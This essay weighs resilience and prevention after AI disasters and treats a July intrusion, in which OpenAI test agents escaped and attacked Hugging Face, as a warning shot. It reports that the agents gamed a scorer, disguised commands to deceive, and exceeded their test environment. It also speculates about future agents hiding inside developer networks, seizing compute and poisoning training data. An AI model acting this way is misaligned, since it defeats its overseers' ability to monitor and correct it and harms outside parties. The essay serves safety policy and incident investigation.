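Some services can get through a shock by briefly doing less. Suppose researchers find a critical flaw in a programming language that most websites use, and word of it leaks before website owners install the fix.

Attackers with AI might try to exploit the flaw within hours. Owners could limit access to their sites until they had installed the update, which would inconvenience visitors but leave attackers with fewer targets.

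This would be an easy case, because defenders would know about the flaw and could repair it with a software update. Most websites can limit access for a day without endangering anyone, but a hospital or power grid cannot do so unless it has a fallback. A flaw in a single shared component could still expose much of the world at once, and AI could help both attackers and defenders find such flaws.

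### Recovering more than once

A society may have to recover from several catastrophes. If it has a 90 per cent chance of recovering from each of five independent catastrophes, its chance of recovering from all five is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. With ten catastrophes, the chance falls to about 35 per cent. The table shows how different improvements would change the 59 per cent figure.

| Change | Chance of recovering every time |
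|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Prevent two of the five catastrophes | 73% |
| Raise each chance of recovery to 95% | 77% |
| Remove the cause after the first catastrophe | 90% |
| Raise each chance of recovery to 99% | 95% |

Better recovery can be as valuable as prevention, but recovery has to be extremely reliable to make up for leaving the cause in place. Even a society that recovered every time would suffer five catastrophes, each of which might kill hundreds of millions of people.

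The catastrophes may not be independent. If each one used up reserves and killed people with essential skills, the chance of recovery might fall from 90 per cent the first time to 85, 80, 75 and then 70 per cent. The chance of recovering from all five would then be 32 per cent. If people instead learned from each catastrophe, and the chance of recovery rose from 90 per cent by two percentage points each time, the chance of recovering from all five would be 73 per cent.

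Some historical evidence suggests that societies learn from past declines. Jehn cites a study of populations over the past 30,000 years, which found that those with more frequent declines tended to recover faster. But most of the declines took between 100 and 500 years to reverse, and modern civilisation has little experience of recovering from anything comparable.

The 90 per cent chance of recovering from each catastrophe might reflect uncertainty about a fixed fact, such as whether engineers can restart the power grid without AI. If they can, society recovers from all five catastrophes, and if they cannot, it fails at the first, so the chance of recovering every time is still 90 per cent. A realistic drill could show in advance whether engineers can restart the grid and, if they cannot, give them a chance to fix the problem.

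AI catastrophes could easily recur, because stopping one system does not erase the knowledge of how to build another. Survivors might still have data centres and copies of models, and strong reasons to use them for rebuilding. Another catastrophe could come before they had replaced their reserves. If replacing them took three years and the chance of another catastrophe was 10 per cent each year, the chance of one striking before they finished would be 27 per cent.

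## Whether a survived disaster would lead to better protection

A society that recovers from an AI catastrophe without learning from it still faces the same danger, now with fewer people and smaller reserves. In the example of five catastrophes, removing the cause after the first greatly improved society's chances. Ideally, people would find and remove the cause after a much smaller incident.

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of existential catastrophe, that could prompt protective action but may not. Some critics call the idea circular, because people tend to call an event a warning only once it has convinced them. A near miss that convinces some people can lead others to conclude that the danger was exaggerated, since nothing terrible happened.

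### Eight conditions for a useful warning

Some researchers who want to halt frontier AI development have listed eight conditions that a warning has to meet to produce an effective response:

- **Likely:** the event could plausibly happen, given what people know about AI.
- **Timely:** it comes while people can still prevent something worse.
- **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression.
- **Sudden:** the harm arrives quickly, so people do not get used to it by degrees.
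- **Unexpected:** observers had not already allowed for it, so it can change their minds.
- **Attributed:** people believe that AI caused it.
- **Producing backlash:** it turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more AI.
- **With a response at hand:** somebody has a workable policy ready, and advocates in a position to promote it.

If an event had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, its chance of meeting them all would be only 17 per cent. In practice the conditions are related, since a deadly event is likely to be both visceral and unexpected. A warning might also succeed without meeting every condition.

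The researchers applied the first seven conditions to three kinds of event. They left out the eighth because it depends mostly on preparation.

| Event | Conditions it would probably meet | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic started with AI's help | Visceral, sudden, unexpected | People might never learn that AI was involved, and would want AI's help in fighting the disease |
| Military uses of AI | Likely, and visceral if armed robots confronted civilians | Much of it is secret or arrives gradually, and armies that see an advantage want more |
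| An AI-assisted attack on infrastructure | Likely, visceral, attributed | People are used to cyberattacks, and might respond by buying AI for defence |

The biggest problem with the pandemic is tracing its cause. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and a pathogen designed with AI might look natural. An AI company could search its records for conversations that helped the attacker, but it might have deleted those records or prefer not to look.

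Attacks on infrastructure get more attention for disrupting daily life than for being technically sophisticated. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut its pipeline. Drivers queued for petrol and the White House intervened. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid was more sophisticated, but it got little attention outside the security profession.

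The researchers conclude that there may well be no warning that leads to an adequate response. This depends partly on what they count as adequate. They want AI development halted, which would take a strong backlash against it. If a pandemic led only to compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, they would consider that response inadequate, but the screening could still save many lives.

### Whether people could find the fault

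People also need to work out what went wrong. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with Apollo 1, the spacecraft in which three astronauts died in a fire during a launch rehearsal on January 27, 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft. They traced the fire to a probable source, a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant pipe. They also knew that it was so deadly because the cabin contained pure oxygen and flammable materials, and the pressure inside kept the crew from opening the hatch. NASA later landed on the moon in six of seven attempts.

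Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what inside the model caused it. Their example is sycophancy, models' tendency to flatter and agree with users. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases in which it contributed to psychosis and suicide.

Retraining has since achieved more than they might have expected. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* describes tests in which Transluce, an AI evaluation laboratory, simulated users in distress. OpenAI's older GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82 per cent of conversations, and its newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 6 per cent. Developers can evidently reduce a harm without fully understanding it. But 6 per cent is still a lot of conversations, and even one failure might be too many for a system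 that could defeat humanity.

Investigators of the July intrusion at Hugging Face got closer to a cause. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra, one of the three investigators, explains that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks in OpenAI's test were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had trained the agents to persist even when a task looked impossible, so many of them looked for ways to cheat. This explanation is less exact than finding a worn wire, but it gives developers something to fix.

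The investigators could not learn much more. Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had permanently deactivated the rogue model. Cotra considers this a mistake, because researchers could have run the model under secure conditions and changed one thing at a time to see what made it misbehave. Similarly, NASA would have learned much less if it had scrapped the burnt capsule.

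Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 to argue that knowing about a possible cause is not enough either. Experts had warned for years that a dangerous virus might leak from a laboratory, and they worried most about "gain-of-function" research, which makes viruses more infectious or deadly. Yudkowsky and Soares take no side on whether the pandemic began with a leak, but they think even a small chance that it did should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. Yet in 2025 gain-of-function research continued largely unrestricted around the world.

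COVID-19 is a difficult case to generalize from, though, because nobody has established how the pandemic began. An AI accident with a known cause might produce a better response. Governments also learned something from the pandemic, since it led to the Pandemic Agreement, although the agreement is late and incomplete.

### Why a warning could still work

People may get several warnings, because misaligned AI systems have uneven abilities and are replaced often, which could lead them to act too early. If each warning had a 17 per cent chance of leading to an effective response, five independent warnings would have a 60 per cent chance of leading to at least one such response. The chance would be lower if people grew used to the warnings, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to.

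A shock can also lead to a law quickly if the law is nearly ready. In autumn 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, because the manufacturer had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent and never tested the mixture for safety. Congress had been debating a new drug law since 1933. In June 1938 it passed one that required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

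Yudkowsky and Soares accept that politicians could turn a small AI disaster into a ban on superintelligence. They point out that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government used the attacks to justify doing so, although Iraq had little to do with them. The example also shows that a shock can help whoever is best prepared, even if their policy is barely related to what happened.

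### The July intrusion as a warning

The July intrusion at Hugging Face tested these ideas in practice. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several earlier events that had made little difference, including a hacker's use of AI to attack nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, and an escape by Anthropic's Mythos model that the company described deep in a 244-page document. The essay suggests that the Hugging Face intrusion attracted more attention partly because the AI companies themselves stressed its importance.

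The table grades the intrusion on all eight conditions.

| Condition | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Met | It happened |
| Timely | Probably met | People could still stop the agents, but stronger ones may be only months away |
| Visceral | Partly met | The story was vivid, but nobody died or lost an essential service |
| Sudden | Partly met | The attack took days, but the details emerged over six weeks |
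| Unexpected | Partly met | It surprised officials more than specialists |
| Attributed | Mostly met | OpenAI blamed its own models, though some people blamed its engineering |
| Producing backlash | Partly met | Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast |
| With a response at hand | Partly met | Bills existed, but none was close to passing |

Attribution was unusually clear because OpenAI publicly blamed its own models, as NPR reported in *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. But SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* describes a public divided over whether the announcement was an admission of fault or a way to promote the company. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the company for neglecting basic engineering. She thinks talk of rogue machines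 lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. People who accept this account will want stricter engineering standards, but may see no reason to slow AI down.

The polls show little sudden backlash. In May, two months before the intrusion, over 70 per cent of Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to a poll cited in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a figure of 64 per cent from a different poll in September. Pollsters word their questions differently, so the lower figure doesn't mean that concern fell. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the share who thought AI was harming society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September. The September poll surveyed 1,277 people, so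 chance could explain the rise.

#### What changed within five months

Companies reacted fastest. OpenAI paused some of its research, tightened its monitoring and built Control Room. Anthropic searched its own records and found three similar cases. Within about a week of OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading companies published their letter asking for the means to slow development. Their chief executives began calling for a slowdown in September. On September 28 OpenAI held back a new model, Astra 6.1, because it failed to meet safety standards in internal tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

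Politicians took longer to become interested. In late July, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* observed that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. When Altman visited Congress that summer, reporters asked whether Hugging Face had come up, and he answered "not really", according to Zvi. But on August 3 the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its data. By early December Congress had three substantial bills on frontier AI, besides the AI Kill Switch Act and a proposed ban on superintelligence.

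None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September, so none had become law, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The AI accord that President Trump and tech companies signed on September 29 is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". That day, Trump also promised that the government would not limit AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

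Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. Its power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the Act in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028, 26 months after the intrusion.

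It is too early to say that Congress has ignored the warning. The 1938 drug law passed about eight months after the first deaths, and eight months after the July intrusion would be March 2027. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But voters approved more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres, so many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than rogue agents. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) finds no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may act first (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

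The intrusion was also only one cause of what followed. *AI 185 preference cascade* attributes much of September's surge of concern to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly about the danger. The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced within two days of OpenAI's admission, so it must have been largely written beforehand. The intrusion probably sped up work that people had already begun.

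### Whether a clearer warning will come

Cotra fears that this incident may be "the clearest warning shot we ever get" for loss of control. The agents were capable of long and elaborate deception, but they were trying to fool an automatic scorer and seemed uninterested in hiding from people. They also attacked an outside company, though they had little need to, and the public might never have heard about them without that attack.

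Later agents may think more about human observers, particularly if developers train them on human judgements of their work. These agents might stay inside their developer's network, take computing power for themselves and corrupt the training data of future models. Investigators might then find little reliable evidence. Even in July, at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators studied contained commands that agents had disguised as other commands. If future models stop reasoning in English, people may have to ask another AI what happened, with no way to check its answer.

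Developers may also remove the warning signs of a danger that remains. Suppose a company tries ten ways of training a model. Five produce models that cheat, three of them openly and two secretly. The company drops the three methods it catches and no longer sees any cheating, but two of the remaining seven still produce models that cheat secretly. Cotra describes this kind of selection as a risk even when developers never deliberately train a model to hide its cheating.

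Clearer warnings than the one in July may still come, for several reasons. Many early writers on AI safety expected no clear warning before a catastrophe, and they were too pessimistic. If Khlaaf is right about the engineering, other careless companies will probably have similar accidents in public. Victims also keep their own records. Hugging Face found the intruders without OpenAI's help, and agents that attacked many organisations would have to deceive all of them.

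Cotra answers the point about engineering in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, saying that only securing test environments is a "losing battle" because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. The argument about victims' records is stronger, but only for agents that leave their developer's network, because agents that stay inside it may have no victim to report them.

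Cotra's claim is also limited to loss of control. If hackers used AI to cut off a city's power, everyone would notice, and defences against hackers might improve, but people might learn little about AI agents that act on their own. So there may be many more visible AI disasters without any better warning about loss of control.

### Whether resilience weakens prevention

After a disaster, governments can spend money on preventing the next one or on getting through it. The researchers who listed the eight conditions worry that public pressure would lead to more resilience instead of prevention. If a government answers an AI-assisted cyberattack with better backups, voters may think the problem is solved while companies continue to build more dangerous systems. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI company responding to an engineered pandemic by demanding permission to go faster so that it can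 build AI to defend against pandemics.

But governments can invest in both prevention and resilience. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912, countries agreed on a convention that required lifeboat places for everyone aboard, to help people survive a collision, and set up a patrol to warn ships of ice, to help avoid one. Neither measure made the other seem unnecessary. Governments have done surprisingly little of either in response to COVID-19, so it is not a clear example of resilience displacing prevention. Few have built up large stocks of protective equipment or fitted public buildings with systems that clean the air.

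The answer depends on whether people could recover from the disaster. If there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, and a fifth of such catastrophes are unrecoverable, existential risk is 2 per cent. A resilience programme that halves the unrecoverable share lowers the risk to 1 per cent. Even if complacency raised the chance of catastrophe to 15 per cent, existential risk would be 1.5 per cent, still below the original level. Complacency would have to double the chance of catastrophe to bring existential risk back to 2 per cent.

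Resilience would not help against a superintelligence that had already defeated humanity, so if resilience weakened the pressure for prevention, it would only add to the danger. Governments could reduce this problem by presenting food stores and backup power as a way to make an emergency shutdown less deadly, rather than as a reason to allow riskier AI.

### Preparing to use a warning

Governments can decide in advance how they will respond to particular events, and the five warning levels that Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly proposed would help them do so. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the main difference between levels 3 and 4 is whether people can still reverse the problem. A government could publish the measures it would take at each level, such as an outside investigation at level 2 and a pause in the activity at level 3. Officials would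 then find it harder to dismiss an event they had already said would require a response.

Investigators need to be ready too. Three people had six days to study the July intrusion, with OpenAI's permission. A permanent team with a legal right of access could start sooner and look at more. Companies could help by storing logs where agents cannot alter them, and by keeping a misbehaving model in secure storage instead of destroying it. Cotra notes that governments struggle to pay enough to attract the necessary experts, so they may need to hire independent organisations.

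Good investigators can also keep people from drawing the wrong lessons. Cotra reports pressure after July to stop testing models' hacking abilities, which would leave developers knowing less about those abilities. Some people in Washington suggested punishing the model, although punishing agents for failing at impossible tasks had helped to cause the trouble. Even a sensible repair can go wrong. If a developer deletes only the training runs in which a monitor catches cheating, the model still learns from the cheating that the monitor missed.

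The public needs some explanation before the event, or it may draw the wrong conclusion. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that political groups now get such different information that a warning may not reach them all in the same form. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that, in focus groups in July and August, a message that moved from present problems to the Hugging Face attack and then to future dangers appealed to both conservatives and liberals. This is only a modest reason for hope, because Engagious tests political messages for a living and a focus group's approval is far from a vote in Congress.

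Officials could practise with a version of the July intrusion in which the agents stayed inside OpenAI's network and Hugging Face never noticed anything. They would receive only the evidence that would have existed in that case, a few odd messages and a crashed internal service, and would have to decide what to do next.
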